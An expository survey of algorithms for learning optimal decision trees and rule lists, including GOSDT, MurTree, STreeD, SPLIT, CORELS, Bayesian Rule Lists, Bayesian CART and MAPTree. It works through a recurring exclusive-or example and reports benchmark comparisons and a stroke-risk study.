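A point score gives a finding the same number of points in every patient, but a decision tree can treat it differently from patient to patient because later questions depend on earlier answers. Finding the best tree, like finding the best sparse linear model, is a search over discrete choices. In a tree these choices are nested, and the fastest exact algorithms all use this nesting.

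### Greedy training

Each leaf of a decision tree predicts the most common label among the training cases that end there. CART and C4.5, another popular greedy algorithm, start at the root and choose the question that leaves the two resulting groups purest. CART measures impurity with the Gini index, 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of cases with label 1. The index is 0 when all the cases in a group have the same label and 0.5 when the labels are evenly mixed. C4.5 uses entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which has a similar shape. Both algorithms score each question by the average impurity of the two groups, weighted by size, and then repeat the procedure inside each group. CART usually continues until the leaves are pure, then prunes the branches that prevent the fewest errors for their size.

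Greedy training is very fast. Van der Linden (2026) shows in *Optimal Decision Trees* that a good implementation takes little longer than sorting the cases once by each input, as long as the splits are reasonably balanced.

It can go wrong when two inputs matter only in combination. Suppose we have 100 cases and three yes-or-no inputs, and the label is 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1 (their exclusive-or). Each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ has 25 cases. The third input, x₃, is not part of the rule but happens to match the label in 15 of the 25 cases in each combination. Before any split, the Gini index is 0.5.

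| First split | Cases answering yes | Cases answering no | Gini index after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 25 ones, 25 zeros | 25 ones, 25 zeros | 0.50 |
| x₂ | 25 ones, 25 zeros | 25 ones, 25 zeros | 0.50 |
| x₃ | 30 ones, 20 zeros | 20 ones, 30 zeros | 0.48 |

Greedy training therefore starts with x₃. In each resulting group, a split on x₁ or x₂ alone still misclassifies 40% of the cases, so a greedy tree with two levels makes 40 errors. A tree that splits on x₁ and then on x₂ makes no errors and has four leaves. With a third level, greedy training can also reach zero errors by splitting on both x₁ and x₂ below x₃, but the tree then needs eight leaves.

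### Solving the two sides separately

For an exact search, the usual objective with N training cases and at most d levels of splits is

errors / N + λ × number of leaves

*Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019) presents an exact algorithm for this kind of objective, and GOSDT is its faster successor. With λ = 0.01, the objective in the example is 0.51 for a single leaf, 0.42 for the split on x₃, and 0.04 for the four-leaf tree.

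Once we fix the first split, the cases on the left don't affect the right. The tree's total errors and leaves are the sums of those on each side, so we can find the best subtree for each side separately. If there are a million possible subtrees on each side, we compare two million subtrees instead of a trillion pairs.

Write V(D, d) for the lowest cost on a group of cases D with d levels left. Then

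V(D, 0) = λ + (cases in D with the less common label) / N

V(D, d) = the smaller of V(D, 0) and the minimum over all inputs f of V(D with f = 1, d − 1) + V(D with f = 0, d − 1)

In the example, with x₁ at the root, a split on x₂ separates each half perfectly. Each half's two leaves add 0.02 to the objective, for a total of 0.04. With x₃ at the root, the best subtree for each half is a single leaf with 20 errors, which adds 0.21, for a total of 0.42. The recursion avoids the greedy mistake because it evaluates each first split by the best tree that can follow it.

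This is dynamic programming, which means solving each subproblem once and reusing the answer.

### Bounds, caching and the last two levels

With k yes-or-no inputs, the plain recursion may visit (2k)^d groups of cases. GOSDT and MurTree, a program from 2022, use several techniques to visit far fewer.

Some bounds come from the penalty on leaves. A group either stays a single leaf or is split into at least two, so its objective is at least 2λ unless a single leaf has a lower one. Suppose the search has already found the tree with objective 0.04 and now considers x₃ at the root. Each half must contribute at least 0.02, so the total can't be below 0.04, and the search discards x₃ without solving either half. The penalty also rules out very small leaves, because they can't reduce errors enough to offset it.

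Others come from the data. Two cases with identical inputs and opposite labels always end in the same leaf, so every tree gets at least one of them wrong. The best trees for similar groups also make similar numbers of errors. If the best tree of a given depth makes 30 errors on one group, and a second group contains all but four of the first group's cases, then no tree of that depth can make fewer than 26 errors on the second group.

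Caching helps because the same answers lead to the same group in any order. The smokers over 60 are the same people whether we ask about smoking or age first, and three questions can be asked in six orders. The program solves each group once and stores the result. It can label a group by the answers that led to it, which takes little computation but misses matches when different questions pick out the same cases. GOSDT instead records exactly which cases the group contains, using one bit per case.

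MurTree has a special routine for the last two levels. In one pass over the data, it counts the cases with label 1 that have f = 1, for every input f, and those that have both f = 1 and g = 1, for every pair. Call these counts n(f) and n(f, g), and let n be the total number of cases with label 1. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

f but not g: n(f) − n(f, g)

g but not f: n(g) − n(f, g)

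neither: n − n(f) − n(g) + n(f, g)

In the example, 50 cases have label 1. Of these, 25 have x₁ = 1, 25 have x₂ = 1, and none have both. Subtracting gives 25 cases with only x₁ = 1, 25 with only x₂ = 1, and 0 with neither. For label 0, where 25 cases have both, the same calculation gives 0, 0 and 25. All four leaves are pure, and the routine can work this out without dividing up the cases. A search for a four-level tree then has to try combinations for only the top two levels.

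The programs also differ in search order. MurTree finishes one subproblem before starting the next, which uses little memory and gives a tight limit for the second half of each split. GOSDT keeps a queue of open subproblems and works on the most promising one. This is more flexible, but it uses more memory and depends on a good rule for ranking the queue.

Van der Linden timed MurTree and GOSDT on 23 datasets, with a depth limit of four and ten minutes per run. MurTree finished every dataset, taking at most 51 seconds, on one with 3,190 cases and 255 inputs. Without a leaf penalty, GOSDT failed to finish five datasets and took about 200 times as long on average. This setting puts GOSDT at a disadvantage because it relies on the penalty for much of its pruning. But even with a penalty of λ = 0.01, which made its problem easier, GOSDT was still 62 times slower than MurTree. Emir Demirović,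 who led the work on MurTree, co-supervised the thesis, but a difference this large is unlikely to come from a favourable choice of datasets.

GOSDT's developers had reported that their program was faster than DL8.5, an older relative of MurTree. Van der Linden found the reverse, and traces the conflict partly to their choice of λ. They set it to 1/2^d, expecting this to allow up to 2^d leaves. At depth four, however, the penalty for 16 leaves is then 16 × 1/16 = 1, and with two labels a single leaf never costs more than 0.5 + 1/16. GOSDT was therefore looking for much smaller trees than DL8.5. (Van der Linden's version of DL8.5 also had a depth-two routine, added after the original comparison.)

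### Regression trees and other objectives

STreeD, which van der Linden and colleagues released in 2023, extends this approach to any objective that lets the two sides of a split be solved separately. One example is squared error in regression trees, which predict a quantity instead of a label. Each leaf predicts the average outcome of its cases, so its squared error is Σy² − (Σy)²/n, where n is now the number of cases in the leaf. These sums add and subtract like the label counts, so regression trees can also have a fast depth-two routine. The bound for identical cases also applies. If several cases have the same inputs but different outcomes, the best any tree can do is predict their average, so the squared error around that average is unavoidable.

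Some requirements apply to the whole tree. A fairness rule might limit the difference in approval rates between two groups of applicants, so whether the left subtree is acceptable depends on the right one. Van der Linden handles this by keeping several candidate subtrees for each subproblem and discarding one only if another is at least as good on both accuracy and fairness. This takes more work than storing a single best subtree, but the method was still orders of magnitude faster than a mixed-integer solver.

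### Why general solvers scale worse

Mixed-integer solvers work well for sparse linear models, where each input needs one yes-or-no variable. OCT, the best-known mixed-integer formulation for trees, uses a yes-or-no variable for each training case and leaf to record whether the case ends up in that leaf. With 1,000 cases and 16 leaves, that makes 16,000 variables.

The relaxation is also weak. If a case's variable for a leaf is 1, a constraint forces the case to satisfy every split on the way to that leaf. If the variable is 0, a large constant switches the constraint off. At 0.5, half of that constant still applies, which is often enough to make the constraint useless. The relaxed problem can then put half of a case in one leaf and half in another, and give each leaf a mixture of labels, with almost no errors. The solver therefore gets a lower bound near zero and can prune very little.

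Van der Linden ran three formulations in Gurobi on five small datasets, with a depth limit of three and ten minutes per run. OCT solved none of them, and on three its optimality gap was still 100%, meaning the lower bound had not risen above zero. FlowOCT, a newer formulation with a tighter relaxation, solved four, taking between 59 and 304 seconds each. MurTree took less than a second on each of the five, for trees one level deeper. General solvers still have an advantage for adding unusual constraints, because this usually doesn't require a new algorithm.

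### Depth, inputs and thresholds

The worst-case running time of dynamic programming grows in proportion to the number of cases, but much faster with the number of inputs and the depth of the tree. Doubling the number of inputs multiplies this time by 16 for a four-level tree. With 100 inputs, adding a fifth level multiplies it by 200. In tests on simulated data, STreeD could train four-level trees within two hours on about 250 yes-or-no inputs with 100,000 cases, or 150 inputs with a million cases (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024, *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*).

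These limits apply to yes-or-no questions, and a single numeric column can produce many such questions. If age takes 60 different values in the data, there are 59 places to split it. Most exact methods therefore binarise the data first, keeping only a few thresholds per column, such as ages 18, 40 and 65. The resulting tree is optimal only among trees that use those thresholds.

A common way to choose thresholds is to spread them evenly through the data, for example at every tenth percentile. Another method, threshold guessing, trains a large black-box ensemble of one-split trees and keeps the thresholds that contribute to its accuracy. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, tested threshold guessing on samples of 2,000 cases from four datasets. Keeping every threshold gave 3,000 to 5,000 questions per dataset, and guessing reduced this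 to 40 to 60. The training objective hardly changed, and the programs ran orders of magnitude faster. The tests used the approximate SPLIT algorithms because an exact search over thousands of questions would have taken far too long.

ConTree, introduced by Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025) in *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, searches all the thresholds directly. Neighbouring thresholds divide the cases almost identically, so the result for one threshold can rule out others near it. Suppose the best tree with a first split at age 40 makes 12 more errors than the best tree found so far. If the threshold moves, each case that changes sides can remove at most one error. ConTree can therefore skip every threshold that would make 12 cases or fewer change sides.

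A second rule removes whole ranges of thresholds. Suppose the search has solved the splits at ages 30 and 50. For any threshold in between, the left side contains everyone aged 30 or under, and the right side contains everyone over 50. The unavoidable errors in those two groups add up to a lower bound for the entire range, and if this bound exceeds the best total so far, ConTree drops the range. ConTree also has its own depth-two routine, which scans the cases in sorted order and updates the label counts, because MurTree's table of pairs would need too much memory with thousands of thresholds.

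ConTree was at least ten times faster than Quant-BnB, the previous specialised method for numerical inputs. Quant-BnB's developers advise against using it for trees deeper than three levels. At the same size limit, ConTree's trees were on average 5% more accurate on test data than CART's, but only 0.7% more accurate than optimal trees trained on coarsely binarised data. Careful binarisation therefore seems a reasonable compromise for most users.

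Removing cases or inputs also shrinks the problem. If two cases have the same inputs and opposite labels, removing both lowers every tree's error count by one, so the best tree stays the same, but the remaining data no longer show the true size of each leaf. The program can also drop any input that is true for too few cases to offset the penalty for an extra leaf. A more drastic method considers only the few most promising inputs at each node. This is faster but no longer exact, and in the exclusive-or example it would discard x₁ and x₂ at the root if it kept only the top-ranked input.

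### SPLIT: exact near the root, greedy near the leaves

Babbar and colleagues asked where in a tree greedy choices do the most harm. For six datasets, they listed all trees whose objective was within a small tolerance of the best, and checked whether greedy training would have chosen each split for the same cases. The share of greedy splits generally rose from the root towards the leaves, most clearly in two datasets on reoffending and one on forest cover.

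They also compared subtrees of these near-optimal trees with greedy subtrees that had the same number of leaves. In many of the trees, the loss from being greedy shrank at each deeper level, although the proportion of trees with this pattern varied with λ and was higher for sparser trees. This makes sense because a greedy choice near the leaves affects few later splits. The evidence does not show that every good tree has this pattern, but an algorithm needs to find only one that does.

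SPLIT searches exactly down to a chosen level, called the lookahead depth, and works as follows:

1. It considers every combination of splits down to the lookahead depth.
2. For each group of cases at that depth, it trains a greedy subtree on the remaining levels and uses its cost as the value of the group.
3. It uses GOSDT's bounds and caching to find the top part with the lowest total cost.
4. It discards the greedy subtrees under this top part and replaces them with optimal ones.

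The fourth step is practical because the program has only one top part to complete. For a tree with d levels, k inputs and a lookahead depth of l, the running time grows roughly as k^(l+1) for the search and k^(d−l) for the final step. With many inputs, the total is smallest when l is (d − 1)/2. For a five-level tree, the best lookahead depth is therefore two, and the time grows as k³ instead of k⁵. With 100 inputs, this is about 10,000 times faster, ignoring constant factors.

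LicketySPLIT, a faster variant, looks only one split ahead. It tries every possible first split with a greedy tree below it, keeps the best, and then repeats the procedure on each side of that split. Its running time grows as k²d².

Either version solves the exclusive-or example. With a lookahead depth of one, the algorithm tries all three inputs at the root:

| First split | Greedy choice in each half | Errors | Leaves | Cost |
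|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂ | 0 | 4 | 0.04 |
| x₂ | x₁ | 0 | 4 | 0.04 |
| x₃ | No further split | 40 | 2 | 0.42 |

Once x₁ is at the root, x₂ separates each half perfectly, so even a greedy algorithm picks it over x₃. SPLIT therefore chooses x₁ or x₂ for the root and finds an optimal tree. If the label were the exclusive-or of three inputs, one split of lookahead would not be enough, because each half would still contain a two-input exclusive-or after the first correct split, and greedy training would split on the decoy again. SPLIT with a lookahead depth of two would solve that problem.

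Babbar and colleagues prove that both algorithms do at least as well on the training objective as greedy training with the same limits. SPLIT's tree is also at least as good as the best tree that stops at the lookahead depth. These guarantees are much weaker than GOSDT's certificate because they do not bound how far the result is from the best tree at the full depth.

In the main experiments, trees could have up to five levels and the lookahead depth was two. On a bike rental dataset with 17,379 cases and 99 yes-or-no inputs, GOSDT took around 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about one, and their objectives on test data were similar. SPLIT was sometimes slower when λ was large and the best tree was tiny, but all the programs finished in about a second in those cases.

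A comparison with Blossom, an exact algorithm that finds a reasonable tree early and then improves it, gives more detail. Blossom has no penalty on leaves, and here it ran to completion:

| Dataset | Blossom: time, test error, leaves | LicketySPLIT: time, test error, leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 159 seconds, 11.2%, 32 | 1.7 seconds, 12.1%, 12 |
| Credit risk | 27 seconds, 28.6%, 32 | 0.5 seconds, 29.4%, 7 |
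| Spam | 18 seconds, 9.0%, 32 | 0.5 seconds, 8.7%, 14 |
| Forest cover | 14 seconds, 23.7%, 32 | 12 seconds, 24.2%, 5 |

Blossom had lower test error than LicketySPLIT on five of the nine datasets, LicketySPLIT had lower error on three, and they tied on one, although Babbar and colleagues write that Blossom's error was often higher. The comparison somewhat favoured LicketySPLIT by using whichever λ gave the lowest test error. No difference was larger than one percentage point. The stronger argument for LicketySPLIT is that its trees were far smaller. A variant called RESPLIT uses the same approach to speed up listing all the near-optimal trees.

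### Do optimal trees predict better?

In 2017, Bertsimas and Dunn, who introduced OCT, claimed that optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than CART trees on new data. Later studies disagreed, and most were too small to settle the question. Van der Linden and colleagues used STreeD to test this and five other claims on simulated data and 180 real datasets. They gave both methods the same binarised inputs and tuned tree size for each.

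| Earlier claim | Verdict | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal trees are 1–2 points more accurate at the same depth limit | Supported | 1.3 points at depth three, 1.0 at depth four |
| Optimal trees offer a better trade-off between size and accuracy | Supported | Higher accuracy when averaged over tree sizes, with most weight on small trees |
| The two methods become more alike with more data | Refuted | Depth-limited greedy trees stopped improving, and unlimited ones kept growing |
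| Greedy accuracy holds up if the data grow in step with the true rule | Refuted | Greedy accuracy fell, while optimal trees stayed near 100% |
| Optimal trees overfit more | Refuted | No sign of this after tuning |
| A case passes through about as many questions in either kind of tree | Supported | Greedy paths were much longer only with very noisy data |

The average gain at depth four came almost entirely from the larger datasets. It was 1.6 points on datasets with more than 250 cases and 0.2 points on those with fewer, the latter within the margin of error.

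In the simulations, more data did not fix the problems with greedy training. When the true rule was a three-level tree and there were plenty of cases, both methods reached 100% accuracy, but CART used 11 leaves where eight were enough. With a depth limit of four, CART's accuracy stayed at about 98%. With more data, a greedy algorithm chooses its first split more consistently, but that split may still be the wrong one.

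Optimal trees can overfit. Without tuning, they did worse than depth-limited CART when training data were scarce, because an exact search fits noise closely, as best subset selection does. Choosing the tree size by cross-validation removed the problem. Tuning the depth, the number of nodes or the leaf penalty gave similar accuracy.

Van der Linden and colleagues also trained trees on 11 objectives, nine from earlier work and two new to decision trees. Optimal trees did best when they minimised errors or something close to it, and worse with Gini or entropy. For greedy trees the ranking was almost the reverse. For example, suppose a leaf has eight cases, two of them misclassified. Splitting it into a pure leaf of four and an evenly mixed leaf of four still leaves two errors, but reduces the size-weighted Gini impurity from 3 to 2. Rewarding such splits helps a greedy algorithm because they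 may lead to a better split later. An exact search already checks whether they do, so for an optimal tree the reward only encourages useless leaves.

Three studies found that optimal trees predicted worse than their competitors. One was by Zharmagambetov and colleagues in 2021, another introduced the Bayesian method MAPTree, and the third introduced GradTree, which trains hard-split trees by gradient descent. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute the disagreement with papers that favour optimal trees mainly to depth limits. Those papers usually give CART the same limit as the optimal trees, whereas these three studies let greedy trees grow freely. In van der Linden and colleagues' own tests, CART with no depth limit was slightly, but not significantly, more accurate than optimal trees of depth four, and its trees were much larger. On one electricity-price dataset with 10,000 training cases,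 the two methods were about equally accurate, but the optimal tree had eight leaves and CART's had more than a hundred.

The final version of the study, published in 2026, covers 109 real datasets and qualifies the first claim. According to this version, the 1–2 point gain applies only "for a given depth limit", and may not hold even then because the same limit affects different datasets differently. It presents the better trade-off between size and accuracy as the main advantage. This fits the benchmark by Billa and colleagues, in which GOSDT's trees were smaller than greedy ones but no more accurate.

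Gradient-trained trees remain an option when there are too many inputs or levels for an exact search. But the GradTree comparison did not tune the size of the optimal trees, so it does not show which method is more accurate when both trees have the same small number of leaves.

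## Bayesian rule lists and Bayesian decision trees

Exact search finds one best tree, while a full posterior can also show whether very different models are almost as probable. In practice, computing a posterior is much easier for rule lists than for trees.

### Rule lists

A rule list is a chain of if-then rules that ends with a default. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, give this one for passengers on the Titanic:

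- if male and adult, the chance of survival is 21%
- else if in third class, 44%
- else if in first class, 96%
- else 88%

The first rule that applies decides the prediction, so a man in first class gets 21%, not 96%. Each later rule covers only the cases that earlier rules left. The 44% therefore applies only to women and children in third class, because the first rule has already removed the men. If each rule counts as a single yes-or-no question, a rule list is a comb-shaped decision tree, as *Fairwashing* (2019) describes it.

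### Scoring and sampling lists

Letham and colleagues call their method Bayesian Rule Lists. It has four steps:

1. **Mine candidate conditions.** A standard data-mining algorithm finds every combination of yes-or-no inputs, up to a maximum size, that is true for enough cases. "Diabetes and heart disease" might be one.
2. **Set a prior.** A list with m rules has a probability proportional to ℓ^m/m!, where ℓ is roughly the number of rules the user expects. The number of conditions in each rule has a prior of the same form. Candidates of the same size are equally likely.
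3. **Score lists by their posterior**, which is proportional to the prior times the probability of the observed labels.
4. **Sample lists by MCMC.** Each step proposes to add a rule, remove one or move one to a different position.

The probability of the labels has a simple formula. Suppose a rule captures a cases with label 1 and b cases with label 0. If we treat all values of the rule's true risk θ as equally likely beforehand, we average θ^a(1 − θ)^b over θ from 0 to 1, which gives

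a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

A rule's score is high when nearly all the cases it captures have the same label. The list's likelihood is the product of these scores, including the default rule's. The predicted risk for each rule is (a + 1)/(a + b + 2).

In an invented example, 10 of 20 patients had a stroke. List A has one rule, which gives a risk of 80% for patients with an earlier stroke and 29% for everyone else. List B keeps that rule and adds a second for patients without an earlier stroke, giving a risk of 67% if they are over 75 and 10% otherwise.

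| Group | Strokes | No stroke | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stroke (both lists) | 7 | 1 | 1/72 |
| Everyone else in list A | 3 | 9 | 1/2,860 |
| Over 75 in list B | 3 | 1 | 1/20 |
| Everyone else in list B | 0 | 8 | 1/9 |

List A has a likelihood of 1/205,920 and list B has 1/12,960, which is about 16 times higher. If there are five candidates, each with one condition, and ℓ = 1, then list A's prior is proportional to 1 × 1/5 and list B's to 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/4, which is eight times lower. List B is therefore about twice as probable as list A.

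With 20 candidate rules instead of five, list B's prior would be 38 times lower than list A's, and the shorter list would have the higher posterior probability. A larger pool contains more rules that fit by chance, and the prior compensates for this.

To get a single list for people to read, Letham and colleagues average the list length and the number of conditions per rule over the posterior samples, then take the most probable sampled list close to both averages. They do not use the MAP list because it can be much shorter than the typical list in the posterior. There are far more long lists than short ones, so each long list has a tiny prior probability.

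They tested the method on final positions in noughts and crosses, where the task is to tell whether X has won. Their lists included all eight winning lines and made no errors, while CART classified 90% of positions correctly. However, they had set the prior to expect eight rules with three conditions each, which matches the number and length of the winning lines.

### The stroke study

Doctors use the CHADS₂ score to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke or similar event. Letham and colleagues wanted a model that was as easy to use but more accurate.

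They took 12,586 patients from the records of Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. All had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, with a year of records on either side of it, and 1,786 of them (14%) had a stroke within the year after the diagnosis. The candidate inputs were 4,146 drugs and conditions, plus age and gender. Rule mining allowed at most two conditions per rule and required each rule to apply to at least 10% of patients, which left about 2,200 candidates. The prior expected three rules with one condition each. One of the resulting lists was:

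| Rule | Risk of stroke within a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| If paralysed on one side and over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| else if cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| else if earlier "mini-stroke" | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| else if narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| else if altered consciousness and over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
| else if 70 or younger | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
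| else | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

The intervals cover uncertainty about each risk, assuming this list is right, but not uncertainty about which rules belong in it.

Letham and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had a stroke than to a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5. They repeated the test five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the patients:

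| Model | Average AUC | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all sampled lists | 0.775 | 21 minutes |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 0.774 | 699 minutes |
| Logistic regression with an L1 penalty | 0.767 | 3 seconds |
| Single rule list | 0.756 | 21 minutes |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | none |
| CART | 0.704 | 13 minutes |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a newer clinical score | 0.677 | none |

The single list clearly beat both clinical scores. Part of the gain may come from training and testing the list on the same population, whereas CHADS₂ was calibrated on 1,733 older patients from a different programme, Medicare, and was not refitted here. The logistic regression was slightly more accurate than the list and took seconds to train, although Letham and colleagues do not count it as interpretable. The comparison with CART is fairer, since both methods learned from the same patients.

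Averaging over all the sampled lists raised the AUC from 0.756 to 0.775. But a doctor can't follow an average of thousands of lists, and Letham and colleagues say that it is no longer interpretable.

### Making rule lists faster

Most of the computation goes into finding which rule captures which case. In *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists*, Yang, Rudin and Seltzer (2017) store each candidate rule as a string of bits, one per case, with a 1 where the rule applies. A million cases need only about 128 kilobytes per rule. The second rule captures the cases that have a 1 for that rule and a 0 for the first, and a processor can check many cases in one instruction.

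When a step changes one rule, the rules above it capture the same cases as before, so the program updates only those below. This reuse about halved the running time. Together, bit strings, reuse and a move from Python to C made the program more than 100 times faster than the original on the same data and number of steps.

Yang and colleagues look for the MAP list rather than a full set of samples, so they can also use bounds. One bound limits the length of the list, because beyond some length the prior is so low that even a perfect fit could not make up for it. For the other, they take the first few rules of a list, called a prefix, and assume that the remaining cases can be separated perfectly with one rule for each label. If even this would not beat the best list found so far, no list with that prefix can be the MAP list.

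Suppose that in the example above, 12 of the 20 patients have diabetes and six of those 12 had a stroke. If "diabetes" is the first rule, its score is 1/12,012. That leaves four patients who had a stroke and four who didn't, and separating them perfectly would score 1/5 for each group. With the prior included, the best possible list that starts with "diabetes" has about a third of list B's posterior probability, so the search can drop every list that starts with that rule.

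Yang and colleagues' program applies this bound only to the first rule, each time the search restarts from a new list. Even so, the bound made some searches ten times faster. On census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, 20 runs of 5,000 steps took 18 seconds in total on a laptop. A random forest took 24 seconds and CART took less than one. Because the program searches randomly, it may miss the MAP list, and it can't certify that a list it finds is the MAP list.

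*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) introduced CORELS, which gives a certificate by solving the matching penalised problem:

errors / N + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.05, list A makes four errors and has an objective value of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, while list B makes two and has a value of 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. CORELS uses branch and bound, starting with an empty prefix and extending it one rule at a time. Later rules can't correct the errors of earlier ones, so a prefix's errors plus the penalty for its rules give a lower bound for every list that begins with it. A first rule on diabetes makes six errors and gives a lower bound of 0.35, so CORELS discards every list that begins with that rule.

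CORELS also uses two ideas familiar from optimal trees. A rule must capture enough cases to offset the penalty for adding it. And if two prefixes contain the same rules in a different order, they leave the same cases for later rules, so the program keeps only the better one. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) points out that the order in which CORELS explores prefixes affects its speed but not its final answer, provided it has enough time and memory.

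On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes. Its lists were as accurate as random forests on those data. The search is much slower in the worst case, for which *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) gives a running time that grows exponentially with the maximum length of the list. With 200 candidates, there are about 1.6 billion ordered lists of four rules. According to *Fairwashing*, CORELS uses a stopping criterion on data with many inputs, so it may return a suboptimal list.

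### Bayesian CART and wrong first splits

Rule mining leaves a fairly small space of lists, so sampling it is practical. In the stroke study, the sampler passed the standard convergence check after 50,000 steps in four of the five repetitions and after 100,000 in the fifth. Trees are harder to sample. When Letham and colleagues tried a Bayesian tree method on the stroke data, it ran out of memory.

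That method was Bayesian CART, which two groups of statisticians proposed independently in 1998. Its prior is the depth-based one that MAPTree later borrowed. With the usual settings of α = 0.95 and β = 2, the root splits with probability 95%, its children with 24% and its grandchildren with 11%. The sampler starts from a single leaf and repeatedly proposes one of four random changes, which Ronen, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixing Time Lower Bound for a Simplified Version of BART*, describe as follows:

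- Grow: split a leaf.
- Prune: merge two neighbouring leaves.
- Change: give a node a new question.
- Swap: exchange the questions of a node and its child.

The sampler accepts or rejects each proposed change based on the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one, as in the simplest MCMC methods, with a correction for moves that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than the other.

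The exclusive-or data from the last section show what can go wrong. There are 100 cases, the label depends on x₁ and x₂ together, and x₃ is a decoy. Suppose the sampler has split on x₃ first and then on x₁ and x₂ on both sides, giving a tree with eight leaves and no errors. A tree that splits only on x₁ and x₂ also makes no errors but has just four leaves, and if we score leaves in the same way as rules, it is about ten million times more probable.

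If the sampler can only grow and prune, it has to prune the tree to a single leaf before it can replace x₃ at the root. The single leaf is about 10¹⁷ times less probable than the eight-leaf tree, so in practice the sampler never reaches it. With 200 cases in the same proportions, the factor is about 10⁴⁵, so more data make it harder to replace the root split.

A swap could escape this trap by exchanging x₃ with the x₁ below it on both sides. But in most trees the two sides have different splits, and changing the split at the root sends cases into subtrees that fit other cases. The new tree then usually fits much worse, and the sampler rejects it. Cochrane, Wills and Johnson (2023), in *RJHMC-Tree for Exploration of the Bayesian Decision Tree Posterior*, attribute the low acceptance rates of these samplers to proposals that are local and ignore the data. Their method softens the splits so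 that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can use gradients to adjust all the thresholds together. In most of their tests it accepted more proposals and found simpler, more accurate trees. It still uses the standard moves to change the shape of the tree.

### How long the walk takes

Ronen and colleagues proved that the trap is general for a simplified sampler. With n cases, its mixing time is at least

exp(nV / 2s² − smaller terms)

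where V is how much the true average outcome varies with the inputs, and s² is the variance of the noise in the model. The bound grows exponentially with n, so doubling the data roughly squares it. The theorem covers a single tree with grow and prune moves only, inputs with a finite number of values, and bounded outcomes. In simulations, Bayesian CART with all four moves also had trouble reversing its first split.

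Kim and Ročková (2023), in *On Mixing Rates for Bayesian CART*, asked when the sampler works well. They studied a simpler setting, with a single input on a regular grid and dyadic splits, which always cut an interval in half. The answer depends on the pattern in the data and on the moves:

| Pattern in the data | Moves | Mixing time |
|---|---|---|
| Every split on the way to a useful split is itself useful | Grow and prune | Polynomial in n |
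| A useful split lies below several useless ones | Grow and prune | Can be exponential in n |
| Either | Add or remove a whole twig (a chain of splits) | Polynomial in n |
| Either | Twigs, chosen with the help of the posterior | Linear in n for a given maximum depth, ignoring logarithms |

In their simulation of the exponential case, with 512 observations and a useful split four levels below the root, none of the 50 runs found that split within a million steps. Using the posterior to choose single splits doesn't help here, because the sampler still has to pass through the useless splits.

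The linear bound is also proportional to 2^L, where L is the maximum depth, so it is closer to n² if the depth can grow as far as the data allow. Each step takes more work too, because the sampler has to evaluate all the neighbouring trees before it picks one. The theorem assumes an extremely strict prior, in which the prior probability of each split has to be below one in a billion with 1,000 cases.

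Tan, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, add a caution that reviewers had raised about the earlier exponential result. Different trees can divide the cases in the same way and make the same predictions. A sampler that fails to move between such trees has not mixed over tree structures, but its predictions may be fine. Mixing time also assumes the worst starting tree, whereas the real sampler always starts from a single leaf.

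They therefore proved a new bound that avoids both objections. It bounds the time the sampler takes to reach any of the best trees from its usual start. For a single tree with grow and prune moves, this time is still exponential in n when some input looks useful at first but is not at the root of any of the best trees. So the caution is right in general, but Bayesian CART is still slow in this case, where greedy training also goes wrong.

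A stuck sampler can make a tree harder to interpret even when the predictions are unaffected. The eight-leaf and four-leaf trees in the example always make the same predictions, but the eight-leaf tree is twice as large and starts with an irrelevant question. If every sample has x₃ at the root, a reader may conclude that the data strongly support that split, when the sampler was just unable to reach trees with a different root.

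### MAPTree: search instead of sampling

MAPTree looks only for the MAP tree. Sullivan and colleagues represent the problem as an AND/OR graph. An OR node stands for a group of cases at a given depth, which the algorithm either makes a leaf or splits on one of the inputs. Each split leads to an AND node, which requires solving both sides. The algorithm adds the two sides' objective values, as in the recursion that GOSDT and MurTree use, but computes them from the posterior instead of from errors and leaves.

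MAPTree computes a lower bound on the cost of a group by assuming that the group will either become a leaf or need only one more split, which separates the labels perfectly. The algorithm explores the most promising options first and stops when the lower bound for the full dataset meets the cost of the best tree found, or when time runs out.

Sullivan and colleagues compared MAPTree on 16 standard datasets with Bayesian CART's sampler and with sequential Monte Carlo, which builds many trees at once and keeps the promising ones. On 12 of the datasets, MAPTree's trees were more probable and took less time to find. MAPTree proved its tree optimal on five of the 16, and its trees for the other 11 may well be optimal too, but this was not proved. Its main limit is memory, because the graph can become very large.

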